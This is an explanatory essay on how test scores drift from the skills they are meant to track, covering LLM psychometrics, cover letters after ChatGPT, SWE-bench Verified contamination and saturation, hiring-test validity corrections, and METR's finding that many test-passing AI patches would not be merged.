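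Even a good match in structure can mislead. Researchers often compare two sets of loadings with a *congruence coefficient*, which is 1 when the patterns are identical. Suppose four questions have loadings of 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 in people, and 0.4, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8 in models. The patterns are opposite, but the coefficient is still 0.80 because all the loadings are positive. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which examines models that answer workplace surveys in place of people, found an average congruence of 0.859 on a work engagement questionnaire, compared with 0.764 for random patterns. Ten of the models had coefficients that looked respectable but were no better than chance. On all four questionnaires in the study, the models' answers also depended more on one general factor than people's did, so the models would make separate attitudes look more alike than they are.

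### Naming patterns in answers and actions

An alternative is to find patterns in the models' own data and then name them. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) gave 50 models 45 human questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, mindfulness and values. A single component explained 47.1% of the variation in the scores, and 32 of the 45 scores correlated with it at 0.5 or more in either direction. The correlations were all above 0.9 for the questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and difficulty in controlling emotions. Two models that seem to differ in all three traits may therefore differ in only one respect.

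To interpret the component, the researchers looked at the questions most closely tied to it. The component partly reflects how readily a model agrees with statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and partly whether it avoids socially desirable answers. Telling the models to answer as a typical human reduced their disagreement most on questions about topics such as inner speech and empathy. This suggests that the models differed in whether they described themselves as having experiences, but it doesn't show whether they have any.

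The interpretation is incomplete. Human raters scored 289 questions on six properties, including inner experience and social desirability, and together these properties explained 22.1% of the differences in how strongly the questions were related to the component. The method may also have favoured a single large component. Plisiecki and colleagues scored each questionnaire by the main dimension on which the models differed within it, rather than in the standard way. If the same response habit dominates every questionnaire, such as the preference for high or low numbers that Meyer and colleagues found, those dimensions will be correlated.

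In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied what agents did instead of giving them questionnaires. They collected 345,667 transcripts from public benchmarks and analysed a balanced sample of 27,803, covering 80 models. For each transcript they calculated 318 features, such as how often one kind of action follows another and what share of the words express emotion. After adjusting for task and scaffold, they kept features that were stable within a task, carried over to other tasks, and differed between models. The remaining 79 features formed six factors: planful and deliberate, from actions, and talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist, from language.

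These factors are a more promising basis for describing agents because they appear in the same model's behaviour across different tasks. However, they are not evidence that agents behave consistently in general. The factors are consistent largely because Zhao and colleagues kept only the features that passed their filters, and three-quarters failed.

The factor names need care. The "responsible" score comes from counting kinds of words, so a high score doesn't mean that an agent acts responsibly. The "energetic" factor had a correlation of only 0.07 with the models' self-reported extraversion. Zhao and colleagues treat this as a gap between what models say about themselves and what they do, which fits other findings about models' self-reports. But the correlation may also be low because an energetic vocabulary and extraversion are different things, paired because the words seem similar.

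### Named abilities or narrower claims

Freiesleben argues that a benchmark score earns a name like "reasoning" only through a tested network of relations. His procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a theory that states which tasks make up reasoning and how reasoning relates to other abilities. It might predict that reasoning goes with working memory but is unrelated to emotional intelligence.
2. Build a benchmark for each task, such as continuing number sequences or judging syllogisms, and check that it covers the task fairly and agrees with other benchmarks for the same task.
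3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score, and test the predicted relations across many models.
4. Where theory and data disagree, revise the benchmarks or the theory.

Success would justify saying that the benchmark measures reasoning *relative to that network*. A researcher with a different network would mean something else by "reasoning". Freiesleben prefers this to Messick and Kane's approach because arguing about which conclusions a score supports does little to help decide what reasoning is. He starts from a human theory to keep the technical meaning of the word close to its ordinary one. Kearns thinks it is a mistake to adopt human theories whole, and would instead build a theory from models' own results, taking model size into account.

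Ilić and Gignac's failed attempt to fit the same human theory shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Models' abilities may be organised differently from people's, or the leaderboard's benchmarks may be bad measures of the abilities in the theory, since nobody designed them for that purpose. The third step must also account for stronger models' tendency to be better at nearly everything. Unless the network includes size and training, evaluators will reject good benchmarks along with bad ones.

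The other option is to make a narrower claim, such as "This model repairs about half of newly reported faults in medium-sized Python projects, with this scaffold." Supporting that claim requires a fair sample of faults and a sound way of marking the repairs, but no theory of debugging. If the claim is wrong, testing another sample will show that. Dewberry's proposal to score assessment centre exercises instead of competencies has the same advantage.

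Kearns objects that people care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it scores on one benchmark, because the general ability determines whether it can file their taxes. But a tax adviser can find that out more directly by testing the model on last year's returns than from any mathematics score. Freiesleben would keep the words for general abilities because they help people describe and predict what models do, which is a good reason to keep them where they do help with prediction.

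Broad claims are sometimes necessary because nobody can test every use in advance. The European Union's AI Act, for example, attaches legal duties to models with "high impact capabilities", and a regulator cannot wait for a separate test of each possible harm. Someone who needs a broad claim can check whether the named ability predicts performance better than an overall average. Suppose a developer reports a "reasoning" score alongside an overall average that includes translation and poetry. The name is useful if the reasoning score better predicts success on new legal and scientific problems, across model families that were not used to construct the score. If the two predict equally well, the developer has measured the model's general ability and should call it that.

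## Why an indicator stops tracking the skill over time

A claim such as "this model repairs about half of newly reported faults in medium-sized Python projects" can be true when a developer makes it and misleading two years later, even if nobody changes the test. *Proxy drift* is a change over time in the relation between an indicator and its construct. It happens in four main ways.

| What changes | Example with workers | Example with AI models |
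|---|---|---|
| The signal becomes cheap to produce | Software writes the cover letter | A weak model's answers become as polished as a strong one's |
| People optimise for the indicator | Ines logs one fault as three tickets | A developer trains a model on benchmark-like problems |
| Test content leaks or ages | Candidates pass on last year's questions | The answers turn up in training data |
| The work itself changes | Engineers review more code and write less | Customers want whole projects instead of single repairs |

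Several of these can happen at once, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For instance, keeping a test secret prevents leaks, but the test still becomes outdated if people stop doing the work it covers.

### Cover letters after ChatGPT

An employer can learn something from a cover letter even if its content is worthless. In economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling, a signal is informative when it costs good candidates less than bad ones. Suppose a tailored letter adds $1 to a programmer's expected earnings, and writing it takes 60 cents' worth of a strong programmer's time but $1.50 of a weak one's. Only the strong programmer will write one, so an employer can judge applicants by whether they tailored their letters. If software cuts both costs to a cent, both programmers will send tailored letters, and the employer can no longer use tailoring to tell them apart.

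In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, which were posted between January 2021 and July 2024 and had budgets of $30 to $250. They split the data at the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The website added its own proposal-writing tool in April 2023, and employers cannot see who uses it.

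A language model marked each proposal from 0 to 2 on nine questions. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the writer had read the details of the job, and four were about general quality, such as grammar. Tailoring counted double:

score = 18/28 × (2 × tailoring marks + general marks)

This gives a scale from 0 to 18. A proposal almost identical to another by the same worker got no marks for tailoring. On a small subset, the model's marks agreed with a person's at least as closely as two people's marks agreed with each other. Galdin and Silbert also measured effort as the time between a worker's first look at the job and the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

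| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut that helped a worker's chances as much as a proposal one standard deviation better | $26 | $15 |
| Change in a hired worker's chance of finishing with five stars, per extra point | +1.7 percentage points | 0.0 |

The later scores and prices come from jobs posted after 26 March 2024, when employers had had almost a year to get used to the website's tool.

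The last row is the best evidence that the proposals had stopped tracking skill. The later estimate has a margin of error of about half a percentage point, so the earlier 1.7 lies well outside it. The proposals' scores were more spread out than before, so employers could still see differences between them, but those differences no longer predicted good work.

Workers who spent longer on an application were still more likely to finish the job with five stars, and the relationship was almost as strong as before. But their proposals no longer reflected the extra time. Among proposals written with the website's tool, those that took longer scored lower. The website could show employers its timing data, but workers would soon learn to leave the page open without working.

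Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on hiring by modelling the market before ChatGPT and then removing written proposals from the model. In this simulation, workers in the top fifth for ability won jobs 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth won them 14% more often, partly because abler workers tended to have higher costs and price now mattered more. The real changes are probably smaller, because the simulation assumes that employers learn nothing from proposals, whereas employers in 2024 still gave some weight to a good one. The model also infers ability from workers' prices and the time they spent applying, because nobody tested their coding.

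*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of Freelancer.com, found that the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51%, but found no effect on wages or on how often workers and jobs were matched. The matches themselves could still have become worse, because the matching rate counts filled jobs regardless of who fills them. According to the study, the damage could be greater in markets where employers have fewer other credible signals.

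The effect seems to depend on what the writing contained. According to *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most but did not win them more interviews, because the improvements came in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. An article from Columbia Business School describes experiments in which generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less-qualified ones by a modest 4–9%. Proposals on Freelancer.com may have been unusually vulnerable because they were so short that they could show little more than a minute or two of effort.

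### Aiming at the number

The cover letter lost its value because software became available, and this would have happened even if no applicant had meant to mislead anyone. Indicators can also fail because people have a reason to move them. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) gives the best-known statement of this, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart first made the remark in 1975, partly as a joke, about central banks that tried to steer the economy by controlling the amount of money in it. Economists expected some old statistical relations to weaken in the turbulent mid-1970s, but turbulence alone would not explain why the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures of money that central banks had chosen as targets.

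The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar observation about social programmes in the same decade. He argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, a school district paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. When an employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place.

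In the second case, every recorded placement was real, but the count had come to reflect which clients staff chose as well as how good they were at finding people work. Ines could similarly pick small interface faults from a shared queue.

Campbell still thought achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence. Pressure to raise a score does not always make it worthless, because people may respond by improving the skill. As with coaching, evaluators can only tell whether the skill has improved by using a second measure that nobody was trying to raise.

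Employers face this problem when they ask coworkers to vouch for one another's skills. Varshney and colleagues warned in 2013 that such endorsements could become self-promotion, even if software chose endorsers who knew both the employee and the subject well. If Tomas publicly praises Ines's statistics, he may be hoping that she will praise his Python in return. This was a warning rather than a finding, but it fits Campbell's argument because people can use a visible endorsement for more than measuring skill.

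AI developers can raise a model's score without changing the model. Kearns cites research showing that selective reporting distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Suppose a developer privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, and luck gives their scores a standard deviation of 2 points. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will overstate the model's ability by about 3 points on average (1.54 × 2). Retesting that version would remove the advantage, since the luck would not carry over.

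### Questions that become easier

Testers who use the item response model usually estimate a question's difficulty once and then use that estimate to score everyone who answers the question later. If the difficulty changes, those scores will be wrong.

Take a question with a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 1. A test-taker with an ability of 0 has a 27% chance of getting it right:

1 / (1 + exp(1)) = 0.27

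Then somebody posts a strong hint online and the difficulty falls to 0. The same test-taker now has a 50% chance. Software that still uses the old difficulty will estimate their ability as 1, because that was the ability needed to get the question right half the time before the hint. The estimated ability rises by one unit, although only the question has changed.

Testing programmes look for this by repeating some questions, called *anchor items*, from year to year and re-estimating the difficulty of each one every time. In the example below, the testers set the average ability to 0 in both years, so if everybody improves by 0.3, every question will appear 0.3 easier.

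| Anchor item | Difficulty in year 1 | Difficulty in year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| E | 1.0 | −0.3 | −1.3 |

Four of the questions became easier by 0.3, which suggests that the test-takers improved by that much. Question E became easier by a full unit more, so it may have leaked. If the testers left it in, the average change would overstate the improvement as 0.5. They should drop E as an anchor and find out what happened to it. Real estimates are noisier than these, so testers have to decide in advance how much a question's change can differ from the others before they drop it.

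This method cannot detect a leak that affects every anchor equally. If somebody posts hints to all five questions and each becomes one unit easier, the results will look exactly as if everyone's ability had risen by one unit. Public AI benchmarks are exposed to this problem because all their questions become available at once.

Unlike schools, AI evaluators can keep an old model unchanged and test it again years later. Suppose an old model that has never seen a public benchmark solves 50% of the benchmark's tasks and 45% of a fresh set. A new model solves 80% of the public tasks and 60% of the fresh ones. The old model's results suggest that the fresh tasks are slightly harder. But the new model leads by 30 points on the public tasks and only 15 on the fresh ones, so about half of its apparent progress may come from exposure to the benchmark. The fresh tasks need to be of the same kind as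 the public ones, or the smaller lead could mean that the new model improved more at some kinds of task than at others.

### The life of SWE-bench Verified

In a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, went from a standard measure of progress to one that its creator had abandoned. It began as a correction to SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023. In each SWE-bench task, a model receives a description of a real fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the developers fixed it. The model has to change the code without seeing the tests used to grade the result. Some of those tests check that the fault is gone, and others check that everything else still works.

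Many of the original SWE-bench tasks had vague descriptions or tests that rejected correct repairs, so the benchmark could make models look worse than they were. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented these 500 as a more reliable measure of how well models solve real software problems. OpenAI also wanted such measures for its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to track risky capabilities, including the ability to do software engineering without supervision.

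Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly at first and then slowed. OpenAI noted in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that the best score had gone from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asked whether the remaining failures showed the limits of the models or of the tasks.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. Another task describes one bug, but its tests also cover two others that the developers fixed at the same time.

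The 59.4% is a share of the tasks OpenAI audited, which were only those that o3 had trouble with. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those 82 were impossible and all the others were sound, a perfect software engineer would score 83.6%. The best model would then be only 2.7 points, or 13 to 14 tasks, short of the maximum. This is *saturation*, where scores get so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate the best performers, and it can happen even if no task has leaked.

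But tasks had also leaked. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that a parameter of that name had been added to the software around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to test what they had memorised. All three could reproduce original repairs or exact details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one task's description and repair from little more than the task's ID number.

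The two faults made each other worse. When a test requires a name that the task description omits, good engineering alone is not enough, but a model can pass by reproducing the original repair from its training data. The hardest remaining tasks therefore favoured models that had been trained on the answers. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, so it stopped reporting them and urged other developers to do the same.

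There is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks, including examples OpenAI published of what they recalled. It is less clear how much this raised their scores. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as scores had risen in the previous six months, but GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by sensible guessing. Because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that o3 often failed, it was also likely to find tests that reject good repairs but unlikely to find tests that accept bad ones.

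The tasks came from bugs that developers had already fixed in public, so the answers were online before the benchmark existed. Better secrecy after 2023 would therefore not have solved the problem.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI models, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It uses only the 484 tasks that work reliably on its computers, and it substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. Both choices are reasonable, but they make it harder to compare scores over time. A model that solves 400 of the full 500 tasks scores 80%. On Epoch AI's version, the same model could score between 79.3% and 82.6%, depending on how many of the 16 excluded tasks it had solved. The better scaffold could also raise scores without any change in the models.

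### When the work itself changes

A test can keep measuring the same skill perfectly and still become a poor guide to who is good at the job, because the job changes. Suppose that success as a software engineer used to depend 80% on debugging and 20% on reviewing other people's code, and that these proportions have reversed because AI now writes most of the code. If debugging and reviewing skill correlate 0.3 across engineers, the correlation between a perfect debugging test and success would have fallen from 0.98 to 0.50. A manager could still correctly say that the test measures debugging, but no longer that it measures "engineering skill".

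The Freelancer.com data contain some evidence of such change. Galdin and Silbert found labels for coding skills that appeared only after ChatGPT's release, and they left out jobs with those labels to keep the two periods comparable. That was sensible for studying proposals, but it means their results don't cover the newest kinds of work. The average job description also grew from 93 words to 130. Employers may have been asking for more or using AI to write the descriptions.

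Company skill lists tend to lag behind such changes. Varshney and colleagues describe them as inflexible and hard to extend, although technical skills keep evolving. Their matrix completion method can quickly estimate who has a new skill, but it assumes that people who were good at similar old skills will be good at the new one. If IBM had used it to add "reviewing AI-written code", the method would probably have given high scores to people who were good at writing code. Some of them might be poor reviewers, and the company would not find out until somebody tested them.

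### What a solved problem shows

Mathematicians have long treated the solution of a famous problem as a sign that the field understands something new. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal signed a declaration opposing AI companies' use of such problems as a benchmark. Howlett (2026, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*) reports that the declaration came a week after AI solved one of the biggest open problems in the subject.

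The declaration in Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, says that AI can now solve major problems, but that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. People nearly always needed new ideas to solve a famous problem. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that AI companies will produce answers faster than anyone can absorb them, and that fewer people will learn to ask good questions.

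Solutions have become much easier to produce, and companies have a strong incentive to produce them. A solution therefore no longer guarantees that anyone understands the subject better than before.

Gowers (2026), also a Fields medallist, agrees in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* that mathematics faces a crisis but disputes that everyone in the field has the same goal. He describes a range of attitudes, from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who try to understand in order to solve problems. For the second group, a solution is the achievement itself, not a proxy for something else, so it cannot drift. Gowers also gives an example that supports the declaration. At about the age of 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but the attempt taught him something about sequences of differences that reading a finished proof would not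 have, and he later understood them much better as a result.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, goes further in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, so proofs that a computer has generated and checked add to what they can use. He also considers it a discovery if a celebrated problem turns out to be easy for a machine. He compares such a problem to finding longitude at sea, which once took great expertise and now takes a GPS receiver.

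The comparison supports both sides. A ship's position is just as useful when it comes from a satellite, and a theorem is just as true when it comes from a machine. But an accurate position is no longer evidence of a skilled navigator, as it once was. The second response, from the mathematician M. Levent Doğan, adds that universities were rewarding people for the number of papers they wrote long before AI arrived. On that view, mathematicians had already let a proxy replace their goal, and AI has made the mistake harder to ignore.

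Open problems are a better test of AI than most, because nobody can leak an answer that hasn't been found, although a model may still find most of the solution in an obscure paper. A correct proof is therefore strong evidence that an AI system can prove hard theorems. Finding out whether mathematicians understand the subject better as a result would take a separate look at what they can now explain, teach or build on.

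### Private, refreshed and retired tests

Evaluators can protect a benchmark from leaks by keeping its tasks private, replacing them regularly, or retiring the whole set when it stops being informative.

Private tasks are the most direct protection, and OpenAI recommends them. For GDPval, its test of professional work, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers mark the results. OpenAI describes this approach as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Outsiders also can't check private tasks. Anyone can look up the `get_annotation` task and see that it is unfair, but if it had been secret, only its owner could have found the fault. This is especially worrying when the owner also sells one of the models being compared. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send the tasks there, so they are no longer fully private.

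Replacing tasks regularly limits the damage from any one leak, but it requires a steady supply of good tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 1,699 tasks reviewed three times each. That came to about 5,100 reviews, or ten for every task it kept, and about 82 of the kept tasks later proved faulty. Smaller sets need fewer reviews but give less precise scores. If a model solves 60% of 100 fresh tasks, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 1,000 tasks, which at the same rate would mean 10,000 reviews each time the set is replaced. The evaluator also has to check whether the new set is harder than the old one, either by reusing some old tasks, which gives them more chances to leak, or by running old models on both sets.

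Retiring a benchmark is easy and stops people from relying on bad scores, but it interrupts the record of progress. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Its scores aren't directly comparable with those on the old benchmark, so evaluators need to run several models on both before they drop the old one. They should also decide beforehand what would make them retire a test, such as a gap of more than ten points between progress on public tasks and on fresh ones. Otherwise a developer could drop a benchmark when a competitor overtakes it and blame contamination. Publishing a retired benchmark's tasks lets other people look for faults in them.

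A company that only wants to choose a model for its own use may be able to avoid most of these costs by testing models on faults that its customers reported last month. If the models finished training before then, the repairs cannot have been in their training data. The tasks also match the company's current work, and its engineers have to fix those faults anyway, so it can compare each model's repairs with theirs.

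## How inferred skill is checked against performance at work

A company that tests AI models on faults its customers reported last month learns which model repairs those faults best, but not whether that model will be the most useful one over the following year. Employers have the same problem with every test they give applicants. Psychologists address it with a *criterion study*, in which they test a group of people, wait until those people have been in the job for a while, and correlate the scores with a *criterion*, the outcome the test is meant to predict. The criterion is usually a supervisor's rating of overall job performance.

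Psychologists call this a predictive study. In a *concurrent* study, they test current employees, whose supervisors can rate them straight away. Concurrent studies are quicker and much more common, and for decades psychologists overlooked an important difference between the two designs.

### Why the observed correlation is usually too low

Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them:

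observed correlation = true correlation × √(test reliability × criterion reliability)

Suppose debugging skill and job performance have a true correlation of 0.60. If the debugging test has a reliability of 0.9 and the supervisors' ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.40 (0.60 × √0.45). This weakening is called *attenuation*, and dividing the observed correlation by the same square root reverses it.

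An employer should correct for errors in supervisors' ratings but not for errors in the test. A supervisor's mistakes don't make an employee any worse at the job, but the company has to choose people with the imperfect test it has. This correction gives a correlation of 0.57 (0.40 / √0.5), which is how well the test predicts performance in practice.

The other problem is that the company can follow only the people it hired. If it hired those with the best scores, their scores vary less than the whole group's did, which is called *range restriction*. Suppose, ignoring random error, that the true correlation is again 0.60 and the people hired have half the original spread of scores. Among all applicants, skill accounted for 36% of the variance in performance (0.60²) and everything else for 64%. Halving the spread cuts the variance due to skill to a quarter, from 36 units to 9, but the other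 64 units remain. Skill now accounts for 9 of 73 units, or 12%, and the correlation falls to 0.35.

The general formula, where *r* is the correlation in the full group and *u* is the restricted spread divided by the original spread, is

restricted correlation = r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The test is as good as before. Scoring ten points higher still goes with the same improvement in performance, but fewer people are ten points apart.

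The same thing happens when someone correlates benchmark scores with usefulness among leading AI models only. Across all the models on the market, a benchmark might correlate 0.60 with the share of a model's repairs that customers accept. Among the leading models, the correlation would fall to 0.35 if their scores had half the spread. That drop alone is no reason to discard the benchmark. But a customer choosing between leading models shouldn't correct the 0.35 upwards, because it is the correlation among the models they are choosing from. If both measures follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring model will be the more useful one in about 61% of pairs, compared with 70% at a correlation of 0.60.

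Adding weak models raises the correlation. If a researcher includes enough old models to double the original spread, the 0.60 becomes 0.83. A correlation between two benchmarks, or between a benchmark and real work, therefore means little unless the researcher reports how much the models differed. The estimate is also imprecise when there are few models. With ten leading models, an observed correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.80, even if the models are independent of one another.

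### How corrections inflated the evidence for hiring tests

In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published a summary of how well different selection methods predict job performance. The summary, which has been cited more than 6,500 times, presented only corrected figures and gave cognitive ability tests a central place. A revision by Sackett and colleagues in 2022 lowered most of the estimates. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents both sets of estimates together, with some later updates.

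| Selection method | 1998 | 2022 | Later update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | – |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | – |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | – |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Assessment centre | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | – |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | – |

By the 1998 figure, cognitive ability accounts for 26% of the variance in job performance. By the 2022 figure, it accounts for about 10%.

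Some of these changes come from newer data, but many come from how earlier researchers had corrected for range restriction. The correction requires knowing how spread out the applicants' scores were. Usually only predictive studies have that information, and the restriction in them can be severe. About 80% of the studies were concurrent. The employees in those studies had almost never been hired using the test in question, so their scores had usually lost little of their spread. Reviewers nevertheless applied the large correction from the predictive studies to all the studies.

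A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Ten studies examine a test that correlates 0.35 with performance in an unrestricted group. In eight concurrent studies, employees' scores vary as much as in the unrestricted group, so each study finds 0.35. In two predictive studies, the hired applicants' scores have half that spread, so each finds 0.18. The average is 0.32. A reviewer who corrects that average as if all ten groups had lost half their spread will report 0.56 instead of 0.35.

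Sackett and colleagues recommend making no correction when there is no sound basis for estimating the restriction. The psychologists Oh, Le and Roth object that restriction can matter in concurrent studies too. Sackett and colleagues agree, but calculate that it does so only under unusual conditions, such as when a company hired at most a tenth of its applicants using a method that correlated above 0.70 with the test. They are surely right that one correction should not apply to every study. Without any correction, some of the new estimates are probably slightly low, but not low enough to justify returning to the old ones.

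The later figure of 0.23 for cognitive ability is lower for a different reason. It comes from an analysis of 113 studies from this century, whereas Schmidt and Hunter's estimate came entirely from studies that are now at least 50 years old, from a time when far more of the jobs were in manufacturing. The correlation may have fallen because supervisors now also judge teamwork and other things that depend less on reasoning.

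Validity also varies widely between workplaces. Structured interviews have the highest average validity, at 0.42, but the middle 80% of the estimated values run from 0.18 to 0.66, so an employer who adopts them cannot assume they will reach the average. Part of the variation comes from how well each organisation designs its interviews, and part from what its supervisors count as good performance.

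### The supervisor as a measuring instrument

Criterion studies treat supervisors' ratings as the correct measure of job performance, but supervisors often disagree. Sackett and colleagues had assumed a reliability of 0.60 for the ratings in most of their corrections. A later analysis found 0.61 for non-managerial jobs and 0.46 for managers. The lower figure for managers raised the validity estimate for assessment centres from 0.29 to 0.33, because most people who attend these centres are managers or want to be, and less reliable ratings require a larger upward correction. The estimate rose without any change in the centres or the candidates.

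*Understanding the Latent Structure of Job Performance Ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) measured how much ratings reflect the rater and how much they reflect the performance of the person rated. It used two data sets covering more than 4,000 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager, and the managers also rated themselves. The individual rater's tendencies accounted for 62% of the variance in ratings in one data set and 53% in the other, while the managers' performance accounted for 21% and 25%. One person's rating therefore depends heavily on who gives it, although some of what looks like a personal tendency may be real information, because a boss and a subordinate see different parts of a manager's work.

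Averaging ratings from more supervisors reduces this kind of error. If one supervisor's rating has a reliability of 0.5, the average of two has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of four 0.80. Averaging doesn't remove errors the supervisors share. If they all favour people who speak confidently, and job interviewers do too, interview scores will predict the ratings better than they predict the work. Correcting for unreliability would then inflate the correlation further.

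Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, call a criterion *contaminated* when it includes something irrelevant, such as confidence, and *deficient* when it leaves out something important. These are Messick's two threats to a test, applied to the measure of the outcome. Cascio and Aguinis add that people's relative performance changes over time. In a study of sewing machine operators, whose work was routine and stable, one month's performance predicted the next month's better than it predicted performance four months after that. A test can therefore look worse because the researchers waited longer to measure performance.

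### When maintainers review the repairs

The criterion for an AI coding benchmark is usually a set of automated tests. Tests are much more consistent than supervisors, but they may miss a lot of what makes a repair useful. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by Parker Whitfill and colleagues, measured how much this matters on SWE-bench Verified. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it into main means accepting it.

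METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of its 500 tasks. Most of these patches had passed the automated tests, and METR counted any that failed as rejected. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, without being told which patches people had written. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their reasons.

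The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the real project had accepted all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with a raw rate of 34% would score 50%. The adjusted rates were still an average of 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores. About half of the models' patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

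Some patches were rejected for poor style or for ignoring a project's conventions. Others had broken something else or had not solved the original problem. The reasons varied by model, with GPT-5 noticeably weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

METR also converted the results into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, measured by how long a person would need to do the task.

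| Model | Time horizon by automated tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The models' order changes as well as their level. GPT-5 ranks second by the tests and joint last by the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length, and five models are too few to establish a ranking. The evidence for the drop in level is much stronger than the evidence for the change in order.

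The adjustment for human patches is based on only 47 of them, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. A model with a raw rate of 34% could then have an adjusted score anywhere from 42% to 62%. Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accepted 68% of good patches and 20% of bad ones, a model with a raw rate of 34% would have an adjusted score of 50%, but only 29% of its patches would be good.

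There is also uncertainty in the other direction, because some patches that METR counted as failures may have been fine. METR assumed that the tests rarely reject good repairs, and found such a mistake in only one of the 27 tasks it checked. But that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and OpenAI's audit found serious faults in about 16% of the benchmark's tasks.

The results show that passing the tests was a poor substitute for a maintainer's approval, but METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. The maintainers were looking at old problems without their usual automatic checks, though METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old. The results are therefore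 weak evidence of what current models could produce with a few rounds of feedback.

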